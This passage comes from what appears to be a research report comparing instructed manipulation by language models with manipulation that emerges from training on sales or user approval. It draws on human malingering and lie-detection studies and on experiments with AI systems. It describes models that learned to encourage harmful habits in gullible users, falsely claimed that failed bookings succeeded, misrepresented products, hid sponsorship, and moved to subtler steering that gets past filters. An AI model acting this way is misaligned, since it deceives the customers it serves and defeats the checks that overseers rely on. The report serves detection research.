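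Other comparisons found little difference. In the master's thesis *Are we honestly studying malingering?*, Brennan (2004) compared simulators with suspected malingerers and concluded that the results supported using simulators. According to *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, research on another personality inventory, the MMPI-RF, has found large effects with both designs.

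How researchers identify real malingerers can affect the result. Across 31 studies, van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues found in *The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* that this questionnaire separates instructed feigners from honest people well. But in one study, it failed to detect defendants whom a psychological screening had classed as malingering. *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* found that it did distinguish malingering defendants from controls, and its authors suspect that the two teams got different results because they had sorted people by different criteria. Even in the second study, the questionnaire flagged too many honest people to be relied on alone.

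### What coaching and incentives changed

Simulators may be unrealistic because they are naive, so some researchers warn them that a test will be looking for fakers. *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures* (2000) compared warned and unwarned volunteers on two kinds of memory test. One was a forced-choice test, which makes people pick between given answers. The other was a word-learning test, on which the researchers looked for an implausible pattern across several scores. The figures are the shares of feigners that each method caught:

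| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice test | 31.6% | 6.5% |
| Pattern of scores on the word-learning test | 73.6% | 84.8% |

With the warning, the first method caught almost no feigners, while the second caught at least as many as before. The warning therefore did more than make the faking milder, since milder faking should have been harder for both methods to catch. People who know that a test is designed to catch them seem to avoid the obvious mistake and make others.

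Pooled results are just as mixed. To their surprise, Sollman and Berry found larger effects when researchers warned simulators to feign believably. On the Personality Assessment Inventory, Hawes and Boccaccini found that coaching was associated with a slightly larger effect for one measure (1.59 against 1.48) and a slightly smaller one for another (1.00 against 1.15). On the MMPI-RF, effects fell from large to moderate when researchers educated the simulators beforehand. Researchers therefore can't assume that asking for subtlety will make instructed cases harder to detect or more realistic.

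Incentives can change what people fake. In an experiment with 231 undergraduates, some had to feign depression under various incentives. Those who faced a negative incentive reported more false symptoms of depression and fewer unrelated symptoms. A test that relies on unrelated symptoms to detect faking would be less likely to catch them, even though they exaggerated their depression more.

### Flattering answers on personality tests

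Employers often give job applicants personality questionnaires, and applicants can improve their chances by claiming to be tidier, calmer or more sociable than they are. Psychologists first studied this by asking volunteers to answer honestly and then to "fake good". A 1995 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin, cited by the business researcher Joseph Rosse, found that faking could raise scores by nearly half a standard deviation. These experiments show that people can fake, but real applicants may fake less than they could.

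Real job applicants seem to fake less than people instructed to fake. In *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) compared applicants with non-applicants and found smaller differences than Viswesvaran and Ones had reported between instructed fakers and honest volunteers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* found the same for questionnaires that make people choose between statements, and suggests that faking on them may be partly "a laboratory phenomenon".

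The average rise in scores may be smaller among applicants because some of them answer honestly, whereas nearly everyone in a laboratory group follows the instruction to fake. *Do applicants fake?* retested people who had applied for a job, this time asking for honest answers, and found that between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants, depending on how strictly it defined a raised score. If 40% of applicants raise their scores by half a standard deviation and the rest don't, the average rises by a fifth of a standard deviation. Those who faked would be as extreme as instructed volunteers who raised their scores by half a standard deviation, and a detector tuned on those volunteers might catch them well.

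The same applies to a shop assistant that strongly steers one customer in five. Averaged over all its conversations, its replies will look only slightly worse than an honest assistant's, as they would if it steered every customer gently.

The size of the measured difference also depends on how the comparison is designed. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* pooled 20 studies that tested the same people once as applicants and once with little at stake. People scored moderately higher as applicants, and the gap was wider in studies that tested them as applicants first.

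Applicants also fake selectively. The pattern that Birkeland and colleagues found varied with the type of job, which suggests that applicants mainly distort the traits they think the job needs. An instruction just to look good doesn't specify which traits to distort. As with the students who feigned depression under threat, a real goal seems to concentrate the faking on what helps achieve it. This is a fairly mild difference in kind, and an experimenter could reduce it by naming the job.

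### Lies on request and lies by choice

In most experiments on lying, the experimenter tells people to lie. Psychologists call these lies sanctioned, and they call lies told without permission unsanctioned. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) noted the criticism that sanctioned lies may differ in quality from unsanctioned ones, because someone who lies on request is doing what the experimenter wants.

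Feeley and deTurck (1998), in *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication*, compared people told to lie (sanctioned liars) with people who chose to lie (unsanctioned liars). They filmed interviews in which people described how they had solved anagrams, and four students coded how each person spoke and behaved. Unsanctioned liars made fewer speech errors, hesitated less and looked at the interviewer less than sanctioned liars did. Unsanctioned liars therefore showed some signs of lying less and another more, which suggests that their lies were not just milder. Someone who learned to spot liars by their speech errors and hesitation would do worse on unsanctioned liars, but someone who watched for averted eyes might do better.

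An earlier experiment found no difference between sanctioned and unsanctioned lies. *Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception* randomly assigned people to tell the truth, a sanctioned lie or an unsanctioned lie. The three groups reported similar nervousness and involvement, and their interviewers noticed no difference in how they behaved. The paper concludes that sanctioned lies are a fair substitute for unsanctioned ones. That conclusion is weak because interviewers who could not tell liars from truth-tellers were unlikely to notice a difference between two kinds of lie.

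*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) provides much more evidence for equivalence. It pooled 144 samples in which researchers had used two or more cues, such as what people said or how they moved, to predict who was lying. Its measure, R, is the correlation between actual lying and the best combination of cues, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). R was 0.52 overall, 0.54 in the 86 samples where people had no motive to lie beyond the experimenter's instruction, and 0.55 in the 16 samples where they were highly motivated, usually because they were covering up a real crime. Strong emotion made no significant difference either.

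This counts against the idea that ordered lies are generally easier or harder to detect than real ones. But researchers had fitted a separate formula to the lies in each sample, one for the police suspects and another for the students. Equal values of R mean that each kind of lie is about equally detectable by a method tuned to it, but they do not show whether the students' formula would work on the suspects. Hartwig and Bond mention a suggestion that high-stakes lies come with different cues, and leave it to future research. Their estimate that such formulas would classify 68% of new statements correctly also assumes that the new lies resemble those used to fit the formula.

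An earlier meta-analysis found that highly motivated people looked more deceptive to observers whether or not they were lying. If liars and truth-tellers both score higher when the stakes are high, AUROC can stay the same while a threshold chosen in the laboratory flags many more truth-tellers.

### The polygraph in the laboratory and the field

A polygraph records bodily reactions such as sweating and breathing while an examiner asks questions. In a typical mock-crime study, some volunteers carry out a staged theft and then deny it, while others who stole nothing also deny it. Field studies use records from real criminal investigations.

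The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compared polygraph accuracy on staged crimes in the laboratory with accuracy in the field. The median AUROC was 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets (3,099 examinations) and 0.89 across seven field datasets (582 examinations), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that staged crimes are adequate reference cases.

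The Council nevertheless concluded that both figures probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary criminal investigations. The laboratory studies had clear-cut cases, better-trained examiners and no delay between the event and the test. The field studies could include only suspects later shown to be guilty or innocent, often by a confession, and the test itself can lead to the confession. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and 60 fail. Examiners press those 60 and 30 confess, while the 40 who passed go home without confessing. A researcher who counts only the confessed cases will find that the polygraph caught all 30, although it caught only 60 of the 100 guilty suspects.

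Two figures can match even though both are inflated. A company would repeat the mistake if it looked for emergent manipulation only in conversations its detector had already flagged, because every case it confirmed would be one the detector could catch.

The Council also could not determine how higher stakes affect the test's accuracy. Guilty suspects with more to lose may react more strongly, which would make them easier to detect, but innocent suspects who fear a false accusation may react just as strongly. Only one of the laboratory studies of specific incidents gave people a stake that mattered to their future, and that study was too small to be useful. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reports that advocates of the main questioning technique now put its accuracy at 90% or more, whereas the Council had called its error rate unknown.

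### How far this carries over to language models

A model instructed to manipulate is in much the same position as a volunteer told to feign. It is fulfilling a request and draws on what it has absorbed about how manipulators talk, so its replies may well be cruder or less focused than manipulation shaped by a real reward. Telling the model to be subtle is like warning the volunteer, and the coaching studies suggest that the effect will depend on the detector. A model instructed to pursue a goal, rather than to manipulate, is closer to the job applicant, who wants the post but has not been told to fake.

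The comparison is weaker for emergent commercial manipulation. Malingerers, dishonest applicants and unsanctioned liars all know they are deceiving, as do the volunteers who imitate them. Hartwig and Bond define deception as an act intended to create a belief that the deceiver considers false. An assistant trained on sales may have no such intention. Its nearest human equivalent is a salesman who has gradually learned, through commissions, to unsettle customers who choose the cheaper plan, and who sincerely believes he is being helpful. None of these studies tested anyone like him. If a detector depends on signs of knowing deceit, results from deliberate liars are weak evidence of whether it would catch him.

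An instruction also differs from training in that the shop can delete it from the prompt. Training changes the numerical settings that determine all the model's replies, so a habit of manipulating can persist even when the prompt asks only for helpfulness. An activation probe can fail by recognising the order to manipulate rather than the manipulation itself. Studies of human simulators could not have revealed this failure, because psychologists' tests have no access to the experimenter's instruction.

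Models do have one great advantage over people as research subjects. Psychologists can never be sure that they have correctly separated real malingerers from honest patients, and they can't give the same person two different histories. A researcher can copy a model, instruct one copy to manipulate, train the other on sales, and know exactly how each was treated.

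## How commercial steering arises without an instruction

Training a model on sales repeats three steps. First, the model writes varied replies to similar customers, because it chooses its words partly at random. Each reply then gets a score from a signal such as a purchase, a click or a thumbs-up. Finally, an automatic procedure makes the model more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones, without anyone having to know which features led to those scores.

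### How a rewarded tactic spreads

Suppose the photo shop's assistant has two ways of answering customers who lean towards the Basic plan. In 95% of its replies it confirms that Basic is enough, and in 5% it remarks that photo libraries tend to grow. Suppose also that 10% of customers buy Premium after the plain reply and 15% after the remark. The shop keeps the conversations that ended in a Premium sale, trains the model to imitate them, and starts again with the new model. Each round multiplies the odds of the remark by 15/10:

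odds after n rounds = starting odds × (s₁ / s₀)ⁿ

Here s₁ is the share of customers who buy Premium after the remark, and s₀ is the share who buy it after the plain reply. The remark appears in 29% of replies after five rounds and in 75% after ten. Real training procedures are more complicated, but they shift replies in the same direction.

The formula does not include the customer's storage needs. If candid advice sold more Premium plans than the remark did, training would reinforce candid advice instead, so training on sales produces steering only where steering increases sales. Training can also strengthen only behavior that the model already shows occasionally. For example, a model that never invents a deadline cannot be rewarded for inventing one.

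In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to bargain with several simulated buyers over several products. They rewarded it only for profit and penalized it for breaking the rules of the exchange. The model's share of the available profit margin rose from 18% to 43%, although it sold slightly fewer items. It learned to refuse low offers, hold its prices near the list price and work out which buyer would pay most for which product. The researchers didn't reward any of these tactics directly. The tactics aren't manipulative, but the same process would have strengthened a manipulative tactic that raised profits.

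### Why penalties favour subtle steering

Most companies would not knowingly train an assistant on conversations full of lies. Suppose the photo shop uses a filter to remove manipulative conversations before each round of training. A tactic's success then depends on how often it sells and how often it gets past the filter. The numbers below are invented:

| Reply | Customers who buy Premium | Sales left after a strict filter | Sales left after a weak filter |
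|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Remark about growing libraries | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Invented deadline | 20% | 8% | 16% |

The strict filter removes 60% of the sales that followed an invented deadline, so that tactic dies out and the remark takes over. The weak filter removes 20%, so the invented deadline still leaves the most sales to learn from and spreads fastest. Blatant manipulation can therefore emerge from training too, if it sells well enough and the company rarely catches it.

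The remark passes both filters because it is deniable, since photo libraries do tend to grow. A filter built on instructed manipulators would make matters worse in one respect, because it would remove the tactics those models use and leave the assistant to learn from whatever it misses.

Lying more often may not help a model succeed, even without a filter. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested models that bid against each other for work. When the prompt explicitly allowed deception, the models lied more but did not win more. In one comparison, they won 80% of the time when the prompt did not mention deception and 66% when it allowed it. The researchers had not trained these models to win. But if the pattern holds under training, a reward for winning would favour fewer lies than an instruction to deceive produces.

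Steering can also become selective, because a model's replies depend on what it knows about the customer. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers are anxious, and the remark raises their chance of buying Premium from 10% to 30%. It irritates everyone else, lowering their chance from 10% to 5%. An assistant that could not tell the two groups apart would sell Premium to 5.5% of customers with the remark and 10% without it, so it would learn to drop the remark. But if it can recognise anxious customers, it will learn to use the remark on them and to be straightforward with everyone else.

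### Simulated users who could be gamed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this kind of selective steering in models trained on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

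They used four settings, chosen because they expected trouble there:

| Setting | Situation of the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
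| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful, at sizes of up to 27 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts).

In the first experiments, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win a good rating from them. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would resent a chatbot that told them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who rated harmful encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in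 those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It still treated the gameable users differently when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

An auditor could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 conversations from such a system has a 36% chance of including none with a gameable user.

Standard tests mostly missed it too. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two published tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. These tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

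The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, which improved the models' scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to raising doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The strict filter produces the same shift from blatant to subtle tactics in the photo shop. The booking tool's error message may have contributed to the shift, because it included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error.

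Williams and colleagues also let a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. They had not trained it on written reasoning, but what it wrote almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Taken at face value, though, it resembles the reasoning of the commission salesman who sincerely believes he is helping, and a detector that looks for admissions of deceit would find little in it.

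### An approval signal in a real product

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

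OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this is unproven, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings.

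OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

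The company went with the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a training signal. A model that has learned to please users should do well in such a trial whether or not it serves their interests. A shop would make the same mistake if it trained an assistant to sell and then judged it by its sales.

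GPT-4o was not selling anything, and its behaviour was so conspicuous that OpenAI reversed the update within days. Steering that costs each customer a few euros a month would be much less noticeable.

### Training on sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly on sales to simulated customers. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronic products sold on Amazon. The prompt told them to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the product description. The models were therefore goal-instructed before training began, and the experiment measured what training added.

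For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two pitches and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation.

Their headline result is a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The absolute rates are much less dramatic:

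| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches labelled as misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, preferred pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The 6.3% is how far one Llama model's win rate exceeded an even 50%. The 14.0% is a relative rise in the other Llama model's misrepresentation rate, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o labelled each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 26 of the 1,024 pitches before training and 26 after. The whole increase comes from the remaining round, in which it flagged 18 before and 28 after. Qwen's misrepresentation rose proportionally more, but its sales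 hardly improved, so its results do not show sales gained at the expense of honesty.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o had to decide whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, which is an odd way to test whether the pitch misdescribed the product. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but 20 pitches are too few to reveal an error rate of 1% or 2%, which would be enough to obscure differences this small.

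The evidence was stronger with a second set of simulated customers, defined by age, income and similar facts. The share of pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, or from about 25 pitches to 37, for the Llama model that also learned from comments. Every round of labelling gave a higher figure for the pitches made after training than any round gave for those made before training. Misrepresentation rose by 11% or less in the other three trained models, which is within the variation between rounds.

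El and Zou found larger changes, in both directions, when they trained the same models to write popular social media posts. The share of posts containing figures absent from the source article rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

Later studies of bargaining agree only in part. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained models to get the best deal for themselves, which made them better at bargaining but less honest, whether they played the buyer or the seller. The researchers offered no reward for deception, and their training method discouraged the models from straying far from their original behaviour. However, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no significant increase in deception after fine-tuning models on examples that favoured the company. It covered only a few open models and a modest number of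 conversations, so it could have missed a small increase.

A seller can also take more from customers without any measured dishonesty. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of the Gemma 4 model to negotiate contracts and rewarded them for their own side's result. In the two largest models, at the standard training speed, the buyer's losses equalled about 90% of the seller's gains. When the researchers tripled the training speed, buyers' losses fell to about half the sellers' gains, and the two sides' combined result improved. Hard bargaining is legitimate when both sides expect it, but the results are more worrying for a shop assistant, whose customers may think they are getting advice.

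### Learning to persuade from examples

A shop could also skip the reward and train its assistant to imitate good salespeople. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested whether a model that learns from persuasive examples will go on to persuade people when nobody asks it to. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, having removed the arguments that used falsehoods. They then gave it a claim and a simulated user who doubted the claim, and asked only for an appropriate response. Another language model judged whether the reply tried to bring the user round:

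| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The habit of arguing spread to subjects nothing like the training examples. An assistant trained on honest sales pitches might similarly start pressing customers who only want to cancel a subscription, although nobody has tested that here.

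Chang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which alters a model's internal numbers while it writes but leaves the trained model unchanged. They steered the model towards evil, sycophancy, invention of facts and persuasion in turn, but none of these reliably increased unprompted persuasion. Fine-tuning on stereotypically evil replies, however, raised attempts to argue for plainly harmful claims from 0% to 82%. Fine-tuning on honest examples produced a modest shift that a developer could easily overlook.

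These results come from one small model, and no human checked the judge's decisions. The high rates before fine-tuning suggest that the judge counted some fairly ordinary replies as persuasion. The test also counted only arguments for the stated claim, so it missed any attempt to argue users out of a claim.

### What the steering looked like

The tactics in these experiments ranged from crude to almost invisible. At the crude end, *EvoEmo* (2025) optimised the emotions that seller agents expressed in price negotiations. The sellers came to threaten price rises, offer special prices to buyers who decided immediately, and make false claims about a product's condition. Models instructed to manipulate typically use the same tactics, so a detector calibrated on such a model might well catch them.

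El and Zou's example of misrepresentation is much subtler. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. One trained model praised its "high-quality materials", and the other called it soft, flexible silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The silicone claim contains no pressure or emotion, so a detector can recognise the problem only by comparing the pitch with the description.

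In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the sellers' and buyers' language stayed bland while their offers moved past the point where the other side should have walked away. A detector that scores tone would have little evidence to use there, although an ordinary language model acting as judge did detect the dishonesty. The booking assistant's doubts about the weather were harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to label harmful replies, it did well at identifying open encouragement of bad habits but could miss the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

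Training can also produce patterns unrelated to manipulation. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers began nearly a third of its turns with the same three words. A detector trained on that seller might learn to recognise the phrase rather than manipulation.

The frequency of the steering varied just as widely. El and Zou's models misrepresented between 1% and 4% of products, spread across the catalogue. The therapy model gave its harmful advice mostly to the few users who would reward it. An auditor could estimate the rate of misrepresentation from a large random sample of pitches, but to detect the harmful advice, they would need to find those users or imitate them convincingly.

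### How much depends on simulated customers

None of the sales experiments used real purchases. El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini to simulate customers, many of them based on film characters. These customers could not return a watch case after finding that it was not silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented details because they have knowledge missing from the simulation. Like the strict filter in the photo shop, returns and complaints would reduce the most obvious lies but leave those that customers never discover.

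In a survey using 49 products, real people preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more appealing. But the survey did not compare honest pitches with dishonest ones, so it does not show that real customers would have rewarded the same misrepresentations.

Williams and colleagues built some of the incentives into their simulation. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took harmful advice then had a good experience. In three of the four settings, the model they were training also played the users, at least at first. They argue that a small minority of people who rate replies in this way would be enough, which is plausible given the result for 2%. They also cite a study by Wen and others with real evaluators, in which models trained on human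 feedback learned to mislead the people judging their answers.

A model can also learn the quirks of a simulated customer instead of a tactic that would work on people. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times the standard speed against buyers played by GPT models. Its average result improved, but it did far better against a newer GPT model than against Claude. The same could happen with advertising. *LLM-Auction* (2025) uses clicks from simulated users to train models to place advertisements in their replies, and warns that such a system may pursue short-term clicks too far. It also notes that an advertisement can influence people who never click on it. A reward or an audit based only on clicks would miss that influence.

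Real customers could therefore make emergent steering milder than it was in these experiments, or better hidden. The GPT-4o update is the only case here in which a company trained a model on feedback from its actual users, and the evidence from it concerns flattery and emotional validation. No one has tested whether an assistant trained on real purchases would steer shoppers in the same ways.

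## What models do when given a sales goal but no tactics

A model given a sales goal but no tactics is much easier to study than an assistant trained on real purchases. Like the trained assistant, it chooses its own tactics, although its prompt still states the goal. Comparing it with the same model instructed to manipulate shows how much that instruction exaggerates the signs a detector looks for, but it can't show what training would add.

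### Cues with and without an instruction to manipulate

The largest such comparison comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and others read one-sided information cards. Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

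The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy. One version of the prompt also told it to use specific manipulative cues. The other named no cues and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

A second language model then searched the replies about public policy for eight cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt either their own perception or the people and institutions around them. Akbulut and colleagues also repeated the exercise with simulated participants, and there they added a version in which the model only had to help the participant decide. The figures are the shares of replies that contained at least one cue:

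| Prompt | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | – | 1.9% |

The instruction to use cues made them about 3.4 times as common with real participants and 2.9 times as common with simulated ones. Cues were also more than twice as common with simulated participants as with real ones, whether or not the model was instructed to use them. A developer who collects instructed cases from conversations with simulated customers may therefore exaggerate the signs twice, once through the instruction and once through the simulation. The goal alone made cues about twelve times as common as when the model was only helping.

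A gap of this size can grow when a detector classifies whole conversations. Suppose it flags any conversation with cues in at least two of five replies, and each reply is equally likely to contain a cue, independently of the others. At the rates for real participants, the detector would flag 48% of the instructed conversations and 6.5% of the goal-only ones. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would narrow the gap, but a developer who had seen only the instructed cases would still expect far too many detections.

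The 8.8% figure is less certain than the 30.3% figure. A shop that tells its assistant to sell Premium may not also ban deception, so the rate could be higher in ordinary commercial use. The judge was also unreliable on difficult replies. It matched experts' labels on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human raters' labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include borderline cases. A model that isn't told to use cues probably produces more borderline replies.

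The judge searched only for the eight cues on its list. Of these, fear, guilt and maligning were the most frequent under both prompts, and the goal-instructed model seems to have manipulated in the same way, but less. If it used tactics outside the list instead, the judge would have missed them.

### More cues without more effect

The instruction had much less influence on the participants than on the replies. The next table covers people whose first opinion was opposed to the model's goal, and gives the share who changed sides:

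| Subject | Information cards | Goal only | Goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only for public policy, where the difference between the two prompts could easily be due to chance. They measured four outcomes for each of three subjects, covering both opinions and actions. The instructed model was significantly more effective on three of the twelve outcomes, one a change of opinion about investments and two about supplements. It had no significant advantage in getting people to act.

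Individual cues did not predict success consistently either. Participants were less likely to change their opinion in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

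A detector that counts cues would therefore give the instructed model a score more than three times as high, although the two versions changed minds about equally often. The goal-instructed model deserved its lower score if it used honest arguments, but if it left out facts that participants needed, the detector would have missed the manipulation. The experiments can't show which happened, because their measures of effect include honest persuasion. They do show that a low cue count is poor evidence that an assistant has little influence on its customers.

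*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found much the same with AI advisers on financial and emotional decisions. Advisers with only a hidden objective influenced people nearly as much as advisers that also used established psychological strategies, though the strategies would have given a detector more to find.

### Tactics that shopping assistants chose

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models:

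| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides sponsorship | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot persuades, sponsored books labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot persuades subtly and hides sponsorship | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked sponsored options about 20% of the time. Persuasion more than doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with the neutral chatbot, and labels did not significantly reduce that share. Even when the chatbot persuaded openly and participants chose sponsored options 61% of the time, fewer than one in four reported any bias.

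None of these chatbots was given only a sales goal. The neutral one was told to ignore sponsorship. The others were told to persuade strongly, and two of them were also told to be secretive, which makes those two instructed manipulators. But the prompts left the choice of techniques to the models, so the transcripts show which techniques the models tended to use.

In the first persuasion condition, the chatbots praised sponsored books glowingly almost every time and described them at greater length, by 67 words on average. They also connected sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes, and either attached caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. They rarely made outright false claims.

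Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about the other books or undersold them. Praise for the sponsored book was not significantly associated with the choice, probably because nearly every conversation contained it. Salvi and colleagues did not control which techniques the models used, so these associations may partly reflect other differences between the conversations.

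Underselling would be hard to detect with Google DeepMind's list of cues, because a chatbot can give one dull sentence to a book the customer would have loved without frightening, rushing or shaming anyone. A detector has to compare the descriptions of several products, and it helps to know which of them the seller wants to promote. In the photo shop, it would have to notice that the assistant always describes Premium warmly and Basic coolly.

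Asking the chatbots to be subtle reduced both the signs of manipulation and its effect. They hedged less about the alternatives and described them more fully, partly because the prompt asked for descriptions of similar length. People still chose sponsored options 14 percentage points more often than with the neutral chatbot. They were not significantly more likely to notice bias than people given neutral descriptions, so customer complaints would have been of little use for labelling these conversations.

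It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept it in every condition, with no significant differences. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions. Many of them seem to have been content with a book they might not otherwise have chosen. A detector calibrated on these conversations would detect persuasion towards a sponsor's product, whether or not it left the customer worse off.

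### Sales goals alone

The flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues come closer to giving models a sales goal without tactics, because the prompt only suggested favouring the sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise similar one, yet 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time.

The models rarely lied about the flights. In another test, when the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, Grok 4.1 always brought up a sponsored alternative and described it in disproportionately favourable terms 96% of the time. Some models left out prices that would have made the sponsored flight look bad. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least willing to recommend the more expensive flight, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. A detector trained on false claims and pressure would catch little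 of this behaviour.

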